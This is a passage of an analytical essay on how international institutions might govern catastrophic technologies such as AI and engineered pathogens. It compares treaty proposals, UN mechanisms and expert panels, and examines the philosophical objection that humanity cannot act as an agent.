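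The comparison works better for some tools than for others. Flu strains share molecular features that a vaccine could target, but a uranium enrichment plant, a virology laboratory and a data centre share few features that an inspector could look for. The kinds of public good that Barrett distinguished also call for different kinds of cooperation. The tools that the technologies can plausibly share are mostly administrative, such as incident reporting, emergency contacts, money for regulators in poorer countries and rules on publishing dangerous results.

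The technologies may also merge. Grant Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, expected bioengineering, AI and nanotechnology (engineering on a scale of billionths of a metre) to overlap. He imagined a nanoparticle that carried a lethal engineered organism and released it only if it detected certain genetic traits in a victim. That weapon is speculative, but software that designs proteins already exists, and it is both an AI system and a biological tool. An AI regulator and a biological one could each claim authority over it or leave it to the other.

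A common regime might also save time when a new danger appears. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, points out that nuclear weapons and climate change would once have been unimaginable. Treaties are slow to produce. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020). A treaty that already had members, staff and a procedure for adding technologies could avoid much of this delay, but only if states agreed in advance to accept decisions about inventions whose value they could not yet judge.

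Some crises spread beyond the mandate of any existing body. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), a policy brief by Secretary-General António Guterres, gives two recent examples. Covid-19 began as a health emergency and became an economic and social one. In 2022, rising food prices, rising energy prices and financial strain made one another worse and affected more than a billion people. Guterres argued that the existing arrangements were too fragmented for such events and that no agency had the job of bringing everyone together. He did so himself in April 2022 by setting up a crisis response group, which the General Assembly welcomed the following month. The UN therefore lacked a ready mechanism but could improvise one within weeks, at least for a crisis that developed over months.

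### A treaty with its own regulator

Wilson, a lawyer then at the US-based Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, designed the most detailed of the proposed treaties. It would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI at first, and could add other technologies later. He wanted every state to join, because researchers can move to wherever the rules are loosest. When the United States considered a ban on human cloning, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to do his experiments in Mexico or Japan.

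The regime would centre on a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society, chosen for their expertise and for regional balance. Wilson compares it to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces detailed rules under broader laws. In one of his examples, a company is developing swarms of microscopic robots to search for oil underground. If the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that the risk exceeded an acceptable level, every member state would have to restrict the robots, or even prohibit them until researchers knew more. The company could continue only by rebutting the concern.

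This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious hazard before the science is certain. Experts would make the initial finding, but the burden of proof would then pass to the developer. If nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, the experts would consider the worst case and require precautions that were fairly cheap and did not take money from other crucial investments. For instance, they might require a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons, or restrict the synthesis of certain deadly viruses until a vaccine had proved effective.

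The treaty would require laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work to register, give notice of regulated experiments and open their records to international inspectors. Machines that synthesise DNA would need licences and electronic locators, and their software would block dangerous sequences. Unsafe laboratories would pay fines, and governments that had failed to supervise them would be liable for major damage. Scientists might have to remove sensitive details from a paper before publishing it. Wilson also suggested an international court to which citizens could bring complaints, or specialised national ones, because ordinary courts look for testable or widely accepted evidence, which is rarely available for an unprecedented catastrophe.

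Member states could overrule the experts by a simple or two-thirds majority. This protects states as a group, but a single state with a large biotechnology industry could still be bound by the decisions of experts it had not chosen if it lost the vote to overrule them. Wilson's regulator would have more power over national laboratories than any existing international body, although the treaty would still depend on states agreeing to join.

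In a 2020 essay for The Regulatory Review, *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, Manfred Kohler proposed a smaller institution with harsher penalties. A panel of experts or state representatives would identify urgent existential risks by a qualified majority (an agreed share above half). A risk would be urgent if the cost of reducing it was rising quickly or if it was about to become unmanageable. Each member would have to act against the risk on its own territory and ask for help if it could not cope. If a member refused, the others could take all necessary lawful action to compel it.

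Kohler, who founded the Regulatory Institute, acknowledged that current international law would not permit such compulsion. He therefore wanted states to add an "existential risk sanction clause" to their other agreements, starting with any they amended. The clause would let them suspend their obligations under an agreement to any country that failed to act against an urgent existential risk. If some parties to an important agreement refused the clause, the rest would replace that agreement with a new one among themselves. One major power could start the process alone. But if a major power could decide for itself when another country had failed to act, it would have a new excuse for ordinary trade pressure, so the panel's independence would matter a great deal.

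Finding a forum for a new treaty would also be difficult. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) found a drawback in each of the main candidates. The UN General Assembly is the most common source of global treaties, but only governments and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The WHO had produced only one treaty, on tobacco (the Pandemic Agreement has since become its second), and its public health mandate does not extend to AI. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, usually prefers non-binding texts. The OECD, made up mostly of rich countries, had only 34 members at the time. The UN Environment Programme had launched treaties on the ozone layer and hazardous waste, but engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside its remit.

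Wilson and Baum thought the best option might be a new body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. They modelled it on the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which has governments and private organisations as members and drafted the convention on trade in endangered species. They also acknowledged "treaty fatigue", since some poorer countries lack the staff to administer more treaties and some rich ones dislike international law or don't want to pay for it.

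One legal argument would avoid the need for a new treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, contend that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely this is. They derive the duty from the right to life in human rights law and from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Their article deals only with AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an engineered pathogen. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. Without an agreed regulator or inspectorate, each government would largely decide for itself whether it had met the duty.

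### What governments accepted at the UN

Guterres proposed something much more modest than Wilson's regulator. He asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" automatically whenever a sufficiently large global shock occurred, whatever its cause. The platform would have been a set of protocols rather than a permanent organisation. It would have brought together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies, scientists and civil society groups. Participants would have had to promise something definite, such as money or a change of policy, and be accountable for delivering it. UN agencies would have reported to the Secretary-General on their part in the response but remained answerable to their own governing bodies.

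The brief lists seven kinds of shock that might activate the platform, including pandemics, the deliberate or accidental release of a biological agent, large-scale disruption in cyberspace and unforeseen "black swan" events. Neither nuclear war nor a loss of control over AI is on the list, though the general trigger could have covered both. The platform was also designed to respond to shocks rather than prevent them. Guterres defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts the lives of a significant proportion of the world's population and has secondary effects in several sectors, so an engineered virus would already have spread widely by the time it met the definition.

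Member states welcomed the idea of the platform in early consultations but asked who would activate it, who would pay for it and whether it would duplicate existing bodies. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, a paper for the United Nations University, Adam Day (2024) reported that member states had come to see the platform as contentious, although he considered it quite feasible.

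The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, kept little of the proposal. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a page tracking one of the Pact's commitments, the UN is to "consider approaches" to strengthening its response to complex global shocks "within existing authorities", in consultation with member states and without duplicating what other UN bodies do. The commitment grants no standing authority and contains no automatic trigger. By mid-2025, UN officials had set up an internal task team and written a short paper mapping existing mechanisms, and they planned to consult member states in the last quarter of the year. A draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) from shortly before its adoption provided for heads of state and government to review progress at the opening of the General Assembly's 83rd session, in 2028.

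Governments at the UN have created two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, but denied the general mechanism any new authority. A first draft of the resolution to create the AI bodies was already circulating by March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025). These bodies can only advise and discuss, so their creation doesn't show that states would accept a strong regulator for a single technology. It does suggest that states find a narrow subject easier to agree on. The organisation that 29 countries agreed to set up in Shanghai in July 2026 also covers only AI.

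*A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), by the UN's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, recommended reforms throughout the international system, from finance to digital technology, rather than one regime for dangerous technologies. It also called for a conference to review the UN Charter, with a focus on the Security Council. Two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the council, must ratify any amendment to the Charter. The five would therefore have to consent to any Charter reform that took away their vetoes, for instance over sanctions on a state that broke the rules.

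### Panels and coordinators

Some proposals would create a common source of advice instead of a common regulator. They are usually modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. Day heard the phrase "we need an IPCC for existential risks" very often in the consultations he attended. He lists several versions, including one in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

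Ord wants governments to explore new international institutions for reducing existential risk, "both incremental and revolutionary". He also suggests investigating whether deliberately or recklessly risking human extinction could become an international crime, and how democratic institutions could represent future generations. He thinks each major power should have a senior official responsible for existential risks foreseeable over the next twenty years. His most concrete institutional proposal, which concerns a single technology, is to raise the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly budget from $1.4 million to $80 million and give it the power to investigate suspected breaches.

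The Global Priorities Project also recommended a mixture of specific and general measures. Its three workshops produced more than 100 proposals, and over 50 researchers and policymakers helped to choose the final three. Two address particular dangers, through rules for research on solar geoengineering and international exercises for a severe engineered pandemic. The third is to build attention to existential risk in general, and one option for doing so was a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. Ease of progress was one of the selection criteria, so the choices are evidence of what people thought achievable in 2017, not necessarily of what they thought best.

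Day doubts that a panel would be enough. Forty years of research on climate change had not produced a consensus among governments to phase out fossil fuels, and a panel on existential risks would have less direct evidence, since such a catastrophe can't have happened before. A panel may therefore be more useful for comparing dangers and spotting new ones than for persuading governments to give up something they value.

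Metzl's plan gives the common institution more to do. Each country would appoint one coordinator for shared global challenges, because separate coordinators for AI, synthetic biology and nuclear proliferation could work against each other. A new body linked to the UN would bring the coordinators together, run regular crisis exercises, grade every country yearly on governance and preparedness, and coordinate emergency responses. A "Global Interdependence Summit" of governments, UN agencies and civil society would start the process. Metzl doesn't specify a voting rule, inspections or sanctions, so the body's influence would come mainly from its grades and its usefulness.

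| Proposal | Mandate | Members and decisions | Powers | Route | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's treaty | Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI at first; others later | All states; experts regulate, and a majority or two-thirds of states can overrule them | Bans, permits, inspection, fines, a court | A treaty under the UN or linked to another organisation; Wilson and Baum lean towards a new body | No such treaty |
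| Kohler's agreement | Any urgent existential risk | States that join; a panel decides by qualified majority | A duty to act; compulsion; suspension of other agreements | Clauses in existing agreements, then a new one | No such agreement |
| United Nations Emergency Platform | Any complex global shock | States, agencies, companies and others; automatic activation | Convening and securing commitments | A General Assembly decision | An internal team and a paper on existing mechanisms, without new authority |
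| Advisory board's reforms | The whole multilateral system | UN members, under each body's own rules | Different for each body | UN decisions; Charter review for some | The Pact took up parts of the wider agenda |
| Ord's proposals | Existential risks in general, with specific measures for each | Governments; no single decision rule | Advice from a panel; stronger powers for some existing bodies | National and international decisions | A UN scientific panel, for AI only |
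| Metzl's coordinating body | Shared global challenges | All states, with civil society; no voting rule | Grading, exercises, emergency coordination | A global summit | National coordinators for single issues, such as climate |

### Choices in designing a common regime

With a fixed list of technologies, governments and companies know what they are agreeing to, but the list goes out of date. A general trigger can cover an unforeseen danger, but states may think it gives the regime unlimited authority. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two approaches. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon and lists particular chemicals for closer monitoring. A similar design might work for engineered pathogens, but it would work less well for AI, because a ban that depends on harmful intent does not cover a developer who accidentally loses control of a system.

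Under a consensus rule, any member can block a new restriction. Wilson wanted a majority or two-thirds of states to be able to bind all of them, and cited the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote. The protocol is a limited precedent, because such a vote binds all members only for chemicals it already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under Wilson's treaty, states could lose a vote on an entirely new technology, which might be worth far more to them than a refrigerant.

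Inspection would still have to differ by technology. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and laboratory inspectors can check containment equipment, but neither would know how to test an AI system. A common inspectorate could share lawyers, procedures and rules on commercial secrets while keeping separate technical teams. But a state might accept inspectors in its virology laboratories and refuse them in its military data centres, so it might stay out of a treaty that required both.

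In the earlier example of ten states, refusing to pay for the safeguard saved a state 1 unit whatever the others did, so any penalty of more than 1 unit would make paying the better choice. But the penalty has to be credible, and punishing a state can be costly. If governments suspend trade with a country that breaks the rules, as Kohler's clause would allow, their own exporters suffer too. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the punishment to the others, which is another collective action problem.

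States will also want to know how they can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state could therefore learn what it needed inside the regime and then withdraw. A common treaty could require longer notice, keep inspectors in place during that time or demand the return of shared technology. But fewer states will join a treaty that is harder to leave, especially when nobody knows which technologies it will eventually cover.

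Somebody also has to declare the emergency, since even Guterres's "automatic" platform needed a person or body to judge whether a shock was large enough. Experts can act quickly and may recognise a technical danger first, but they cannot claim to speak for the people who would bear the consequences. A vote of governments has more legitimacy but takes longer. As a compromise, a small panel could declare an emergency that would lapse after a few weeks unless a majority of states renewed it.

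Day argues that the decision-makers should be diverse because varied groups of amateurs find better solutions than small groups of experts. One study he cites, by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, consists of a mathematical model and computer simulations. It supports including people with different ways of thinking on a panel, but provides little evidence about how governments or experts behave in a crisis.

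### An AI-designed pathogen

Suppose a company in one country offers an AI system that can design genomes. A small group in a second country uses it to alter a virus, orders the DNA from a supplier in a third and releases the virus in a fourth. Doctors there notice a cluster of unusually severe pneumonia cases.

Under the International Health Regulations, that country has to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that the outbreak may be an international emergency. On the advice of experts, the WHO's director-general can then declare an emergency and recommend measures. But the WHO cannot force the AI company to hand over records of its customers' requests, and it cannot enter the group's laboratory without the second country's consent.

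The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prevent anyone on their territory from making biological weapons. A government that suspects an attack can turn to the UN Secretary-General or the Security Council, but it may be unclear in the first weeks whether an outbreak came from an attack, a laboratory accident or nature. The UN's scientific panel on AI could discuss the case in a later report, but it has no power to examine the AI system involved or to order the company to withdraw it.

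These bodies could have conflicting aims as well as gaps between them. Health officials would want the genome published at once so that laboratories everywhere could start work on tests and vaccines. Weapons experts might want parts of it kept secret to make the attack harder to copy. AI specialists might want the company to publish how the group had evaded its safeguards so that other developers could fix the same fault, even though this would also help imitators. No institution has the authority to decide which of these aims takes priority.

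Wilson's treaty could have allowed the earliest action. If the experts had found reasonable grounds for concern about AI systems that design genomes, they could have required the company to adopt safeguards and the DNA supplier to screen orders before anyone placed one. Under Kohler's agreement, a panel could have declared the virus an urgent existential risk, and all four countries would then have had to act or face penalties. Metzl's national coordinators would have known whom to call in the other countries. The Emergency Platform could have brought the company, the supplier, the WHO and the governments together, but only after the outbreak had become a global shock, and it could not have compelled any of them to act.

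Much of this could also happen without a common body. The WHO, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention and the AI institutions could agree in advance that an outbreak of suspicious origin would oblige AI companies and DNA suppliers to preserve their records and share them with a joint investigation team. They could also agree on who decides whether to publish a genome. This would require compatible rules in several organisations with different members, and somebody would have to notice if one organisation fell behind. A single regime would make it clearer who was in charge, but in either case investigators would see an AI company's records only if its government had agreed to let them.

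### One body or several linked ones

Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether one institution or many should govern AI, and drew their evidence from the history of trade, environmental and other regimes. They define centralisation as a matter of degree, ranging from an umbrella body with authority over an issue to a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and rules. They wrote only about AI, so applying their analysis to several technologies is an extrapolation, and some of the difficulties they describe would probably grow as a regime covered more technologies.

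The main attraction of a single body is that it could keep the rules for different technologies from conflicting. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. The ozone regime was therefore making the climate regime's problem worse, and no authority above them could settle the matter. The protocol's members did not correct this until the Kigali Amendment. A regime that covered both problems might have noticed the conflict sooner. Similarly, a regime that covered both AI and pathogens could weigh the benefits of publishing a genome against the risk of its misuse.

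A central body can also have more political influence. The World Trade Organization (WTO) made rules such as equal treatment of all members the foundation of world trade. It also influenced environmental treaties, whose negotiators avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with its rules. Cihon and colleagues count this as evidence of power, but it also shows that a powerful institution can hinder goals other than its own. They add that the WTO, like the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, had American support and may only have formalized power that already existed. Centralization alone would therefore not make a body for dangerous technologies powerful.

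Taking part in one body tends to be cheaper than taking part in several. Hundreds of environmental agreements oblige governments to send delegates to different meetings and write separate reports, which is hardest on poorer states and small campaign groups. Separate technology bodies would also have to compete for the same scarce specialists, as organisations working on AI already did when Cihon and colleagues wrote.

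When several institutions deal with a problem, governments can choose the one most likely to give them what they want. Cihon and colleagues call this forum shopping. Developed states kept intellectual property in trade away from the UN's trade and development conference, pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and finally took it to the WTO, over the objections of developing states. A country that wanted weak rules on AI-designed organisms could similarly argue that they were a health matter or a weapons matter, depending on which forum favoured weaker rules at the time. But forum shopping can also break a deadlock, and that option would be lost if there were only one forum. Campaigners and governments frustrated with slow talks on landmines took the issue elsewhere and obtained a treaty banning them.

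Trade negotiations also show how slow a large central regime can be. Nineteen countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered harder subjects, so the number of parties doesn't fully explain the delay. Progress also tends to be difficult when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Cihon and colleagues saw both conditions in AI. A small group of like-minded states might act faster, though others would remain outside its rules.

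A central body can be brittle once established. Companies need to lobby only one place, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic. They acknowledge that having several bodies can also favor powerful interests, which can afford to send people to every meeting. The prominent failure of a central body could discredit later and better proposals, and a weak one that survives can block them. They point out that an arrangement of many bodies fails completely only if all of them fail together.

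That last claim holds only where the bodies can stand in for one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three independent bodies has a 20% chance of failing in a crisis. If any one of them could handle the crisis alone, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the response works 99.2% of the time. If each controls a different necessary step, such as detecting the outbreak, tracing the DNA and obtaining the AI records, the chance that all three work is 0.8³, or about 51%. A single body with the same 20% chance of failure would work 80% of the time, which is worse than the first arrangement but better than the second. The AI-designed pathogen is closer to the second case, so the response depends on whether each step has a backup, which a single regime could provide or fail to provide.

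Every treaty involves a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept legal obligations few so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later withdrew anyway. Covering several technologies makes this trade-off harder. A government that would accept strict rules on pathogens but not on military AI could sign only the pathogen treaty if the two were separate. If one treaty covered both, it might refuse to sign or insist on weak rules for both. Bundling could occasionally help, if a state accepted a rule it disliked in exchange for one it wanted, but each of the important states would have to want something in the package enough to accept the rest.

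Cihon and colleagues conclude that design details matter more than the number of institutions, and that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They suggest ways to keep such a body adaptable, including periodic renegotiation, rules that expire unless members renew them, and modules that states can add over time. A modular regime for several technologies could begin with shared emergency contacts, incident reports and a scientific panel, then add a separate agreement on each technology once enough states were willing to sign.

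In the meantime, they recommend watching whether the existing bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps without a central authority telling them to. If the health, weapons and AI bodies could not agree on a procedure for a suspicious outbreak even after several joint exercises, this would be a reason to put one institution in charge. But it might equally mean that their most powerful members did not want a procedure, in which case moving the dispute into a single institution would be unlikely to settle it.

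## The objection that humanity is not an agent and cannot choose

A world authority and a treaty covering several technologies would both need founders. Critics object that "humanity", to which many advocates assign that task, is not an agent that could take it on. Their argument has four steps:

1. Advice is useful only if some agent could follow it.
2. A group is an agent only if it has a way of settling on common aims and judgments and of acting on them.
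3. Humanity has no such way.
4. So the advice that humanity should create an institution has no addressee.

The argument does not address whether the institution would be good. Someone could accept everything Bostrom wrote about black balls and still conclude that nobody can act on it.

An advocate might answer that humanity could become able to decide by founding a world body. Critics call this circular, because founding the body seems to require the same coordination it was meant to supply. Suppose states cannot agree on how to control dangerous pathogens, and somebody proposes a body with the power to make them cooperate. The states would first have to agree on its powers, its budget and who runs it. Without that agreement the body would never exist, and states capable of reaching it could perhaps have agreed about the pathogens directly.

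### Who raises the objection

Readers raised this objection as soon as a draft of Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world appeared online. One commenter said that whether a drastic change is right matters only to someone who could bring it about, and saw no sign that any person or group ever could. Another expected the world to leave the semi-anarchic condition slowly, through many small decisions, since no single group can decide for the world beforehand. In a further comment, a reader called the condition a stable equilibrium, because everyone outside a new power would feel threatened and attack it as soon as it began to form, and the victorious coalition would then fall apart through mistrust. These were passing remarks, and the last argument is too strong, because it would also rule out the mergers that turned small territories into large states. But it explains why a gradual exit might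 stall.

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford accepts the premise for a different reason. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), he asks who could legitimately decide what to do if astronomers detected an alien signal. He thinks that no individual or single state should decide, and that the world lacks the "global political architecture" to decide for humanity as a whole. Astronomers have agreed on principles for such an event, but these are voluntary and unenforceable. Crawford considers the UN largely powerless in global crises, mainly because its members cannot agree. He concludes that the world needs much stronger global institutions, probably including a stronger and more democratic UN, to deal with other existential risks. But the members that cannot agree now would have to create these institutions, which is a reason to doubt that they are attainable.

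### Humanity's perspective in *The Precipice*

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* is probably the best-known attempt to reason from humanity's point of view. Ethicists usually ask what a person should do, but Ord also asks what humanity as a whole, including past and future generations, should do. He compares present-day humanity to an infant with a long adulthood ahead, and argues that humanity shows a lack of patience, prudence and wisdom by risking its future.

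Ord's "grand strategy for humanity" has three phases. Humanity would first reach "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then take as long as it needed for a "long reflection" on which future is best, and finally bring that future about. Ord thinks this is feasible because humanity's future is almost entirely within humanity's control.

That is true in the sense that human acts will determine most of what happens. It doesn't follow that anyone controls their combined effect, just as no driver on a motorway controls the traffic jam. The comparison with a prudent person also fails, because someone who saves for old age benefits from their own sacrifice. If a country gives up a profitable technology to make later generations safer everywhere, the people who make the sacrifice are not the people who benefit, and they can refuse.

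Ord could reply that humanity's perspective is a standard for judging outcomes, not an instruction. A doctor can say that a population has become less healthy without supposing that the population makes decisions. Ord has mentioned unified decision-making by the whole world only as a hypothetical, and his practical proposals, such as a senior official for existential risk in each major power, are for particular governments. This reply works less well for the long reflection, because somebody would have to organise it, declare it finished and stop impatient states or companies from settling the matter first.

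### What a group needs in order to choose

Companies, courts and states show that groups can be agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that has views about how the world is, aims for how it should be, and the ability to act on those aims based on those views. A group that does this consistently is a group agent, even if its members disagree. A company, for example, can sign a contract that some of its directors opposed.

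In *What 'We'?*, the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith (2015) uses an undemanding test of whether a group is an agent. She starts from conditions proposed by Pettit and David Schweikard, under which the members act jointly to set goals, form judgments and choose who will act, but argues that one person can do much of this for the rest. A group passes if somebody sets compatible goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two people intend to take the results into account in their own decisions, and somebody assigns the roles. A few neighbours organising a street party could pass. Humanity fails even this test, because no procedure exists whose results people everywhere intend to take into account. The UN may be an agent in some matters, such as when the Security Council imposes sanctions, but it is an organisation of governments, and most of humanity has no part in its decisions.

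A voting procedure would not be enough either, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another. Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. For example, three blocs of states with equal votes might be considering a new technology. All three accept that they should create a world body if and only if the technology needs control and a world body can be trusted.

| | The technology needs control | A world body can be trusted | Create the body |
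|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's position is consistent. Bloc B sees the danger but opposes creating the body because it fears it. Bloc C opposes creating the body because it sees no danger, though it would trust the body. Together, however, the blocs accept both reasons for creating the body but refuse to create it.

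The blocs could vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever conclusion follows, but they would then create a body that two of the three opposed. Bloc B could prevent this by pretending to see no need for control, which would reverse the majority on the first reason. Alternatively, the blocs could vote only on whether to create the body. They would reject it, but without a common reason, so if the technology later proved dangerous beyond doubt, nobody could infer from the earlier decision what the group would do. The blocs would also need a way to choose between the two procedures before using either.

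List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all members alike, and decides every proposition by the same method, using only the votes on that proposition. In practice, groups avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. A committee that notices a contradiction may reopen one of its votes or let its chair decide. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a group agent on a world scale. But the members of such an agent would sometimes have to carry out decisions that most of them had voted against, and few states have agreed to that on matters of survival.

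### Whether humanity can have obligations without being an agent

Philosophers have mostly discussed the objection in terms of obligations. They start from the principle that "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Lawford-Smith describes a student whose flatmate has locked her in the bathroom on the day of a protest. No law of nature rules out her attending, but she can't go, so she has no duty to. In the relevant sense, a person can do something if they would probably succeed by trying. It is hard to say what trying would consist of for an unorganised group such as humanity. Lawford-Smith therefore considers duties assigned to humanity "impotent", whether they concern climate change, poverty or armed intervention to stop atrocities.

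In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), the philosopher Bill Wringe grants that the world's population is not an agent but argues that it can still have duties, because the people who must act on a duty need not be the ones who bear it. If small children at a theatre ought to keep fairly quiet, it is their parents who have to do something about it. He suggests that the German people in 1945 may have had a duty to bring Nazi leaders to justice, although no individual or German state could hold a trial. Individual Germans would then have had a duty to help build a state with just courts. On this view, the claim that humanity should control dangerous technologies is addressed to everyone who could help organise that control.

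Wringe also answers the charge of circularity. If a group had to be an agent already in order to become one, no company or club could ever have begun. The founders of a company act as individuals when they adopt its decision procedure. A group may also have duties if it is merely able to become an agent, just as a debtor with no cash in hand still has to repay a loan if he can go to the bank. This resolves the logical circularity, but the practical difficulty remains, since the states that would have to found a world body are the ones whose failure to cooperate made it seem necessary.

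Wringe admits that his account often leaves it unclear which individuals have to do what, especially where political obstacles are large or several routes lead to the same goal. He finds this unsurprising, because people in complicated situations often struggle to work out their duties. But the account leaves out most of what a reader would want to know about choosing between a world authority, a multilateral regime and dispersed control. A civil servant in Delhi and an engineer in California might both learn that they ought to help, and then work to establish incompatible institutions.

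Wringe's later paper, *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2020), disputes Lawford-Smith's understanding of "can". It describes a leaking boat near the shore that will stay afloat if the passengers who can swim jump out. No swimmer can save the boat alone, and the swimmers have no time to set up a decision procedure. If they all stay aboard and the non-swimmers drown, the swimmers can hardly plead that they could not have prevented it, because they could have done so together without being a group agent.

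Humanity is in a less favourable position than the swimmers, because everybody on the boat can see both the danger and the remedy, and each swimmer's part is the same simple act. The soldiers of the German army in 1940, whom Lawford-Smith and Wringe both discuss, may be a closer comparison. Lawford-Smith holds that they could not have mounted a coup against Hitler, because each had good reason to distrust the others. Wringe replies that they would have stopped him if each had tried in the right way, so in the plural sense they could have. Both claims can be true, but Lawford-Smith's seems more useful to somebody deciding what to attempt, because mutual distrust is also a large part of what keeps armed rivals from cooperating.

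Other philosophers take positions between these two. Felix Pinkert, whose conditions Wringe quotes and rejects, holds that people are immediately able to do something together only if exactly one pattern of action stands out and each person believes her part in it is necessary. People may also become able to act together in steps, if they know what each step leads to. No single pattern stands out for humanity as long as informed people disagree about which institution to build. Schwenkenbecher's *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* argues that people in unstructured groups can hold duties jointly. According to Wringe, however, she denies that humanity as a whole can have such duties, because its members cannot coordinate well enough.

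### Duties to form a group

Lawford-Smith still thinks people should act, and she develops a proposal by the philosopher Stephanie Collins. Collins argued in 2013 that when no existing group could secure an important good, individuals have duties to take steps towards forming one. They can say that they will cooperate if others do, respond when others say the same, and persuade those who hesitate. Once the group exists, it has duties of its own and can assign tasks to its members.

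Her example of a broken-down car shows why the willingness has to be conditional. Moving the car takes three people, and two of them refuse to help because they dislike the driver. The third has no duty to push alone, since that would be useless. But she can say she would push if they did, which takes her almost no effort.

Treaties already contain a device of this kind. The WHO Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so a government that ratifies early is bound only if enough others ratify too. The nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by all 44 states on a named list, which protects each of them from being bound while the others stay free, but also lets any one of them block the treaty.

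Lawford-Smith concedes that everyone could fulfil these duties and still fail. Willing people may disagree about the group's aims, or about who should lead or take the most dangerous role. She thinks success is more likely where people already have a constitution, clear goals or established roles, which is an argument for extending existing institutions before inventing new ones. People who share a goal can sometimes adjust to one another without being organised, as strangers on a train might to restrain an attacker. This works only when everyone wants the same outcome and roughly knows what to do, and neither condition holds for advanced AI.

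Her view also implies that nobody may be responsible for a harm that many people cause together. If a hundred people, unaware of one another, each drop litter into a small lake and the fish die, she holds each responsible for littering but nobody for killing the fish. Bostrom's type 2b vulnerabilities, in which small harms add up, have this structure. Lawford-Smith accepts that when no agent controlled an outcome, one may lament the suffering but may not call it avoidable. Many people would find that hard to accept about the end of civilisation, but she replies that their dissatisfaction does not justify saying something false.

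### Building an agent in stages

The circularity is less serious if states can begin with a small agreement that makes the next one easier. In 1951, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty that placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, whose decisions could bind them. Coal and steel were then essential for making weapons, and France and Germany had been at war six years earlier. The six states started without a European agent to act for them, and their arrangement grew into the European Union, which has a parliament, a court and 27 members.

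The founders of the United States bypassed a similar obstacle. Under the Articles of Confederation, any amendment required the consent of all thirteen states. The 1787 Constitution needed only nine ratifications to take effect among the states that ratified it. Rhode Island, the last of the thirteen to join, did so in 1790, after the new government had begun work and Congress had started to consider restricting trade with it. A core group can therefore form an agent first and then make it harder for others to stay out.

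Both cases support the claim that agency can grow, but they also show its limits. The six European states had a common adversary in the Soviet Union and American support. Seventy-five years later, EU members still command their own armies, most foreign policy decisions require unanimity, and one member has left. The group is therefore weakest on the most sensitive matters. The staged approach also needs time. It might suit the kind of modular regime that Cihon and colleagues suggest, which could add powers over decades, but it would not help if a type 1 technology arrived next year. An organisation that grows by small steps may also end up with powers that voters in the founding states would have refused to grant all at once.

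### When a few actors are enough

Much of the advice given to humanity doesn't require everyone's participation. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the leaders of nine governments could end the danger from existing arsenals. Lawford-Smith similarly points out that stopping climate change doesn't require action by every person in the world. In such cases, an author can name the people who should act instead of writing "humanity should".

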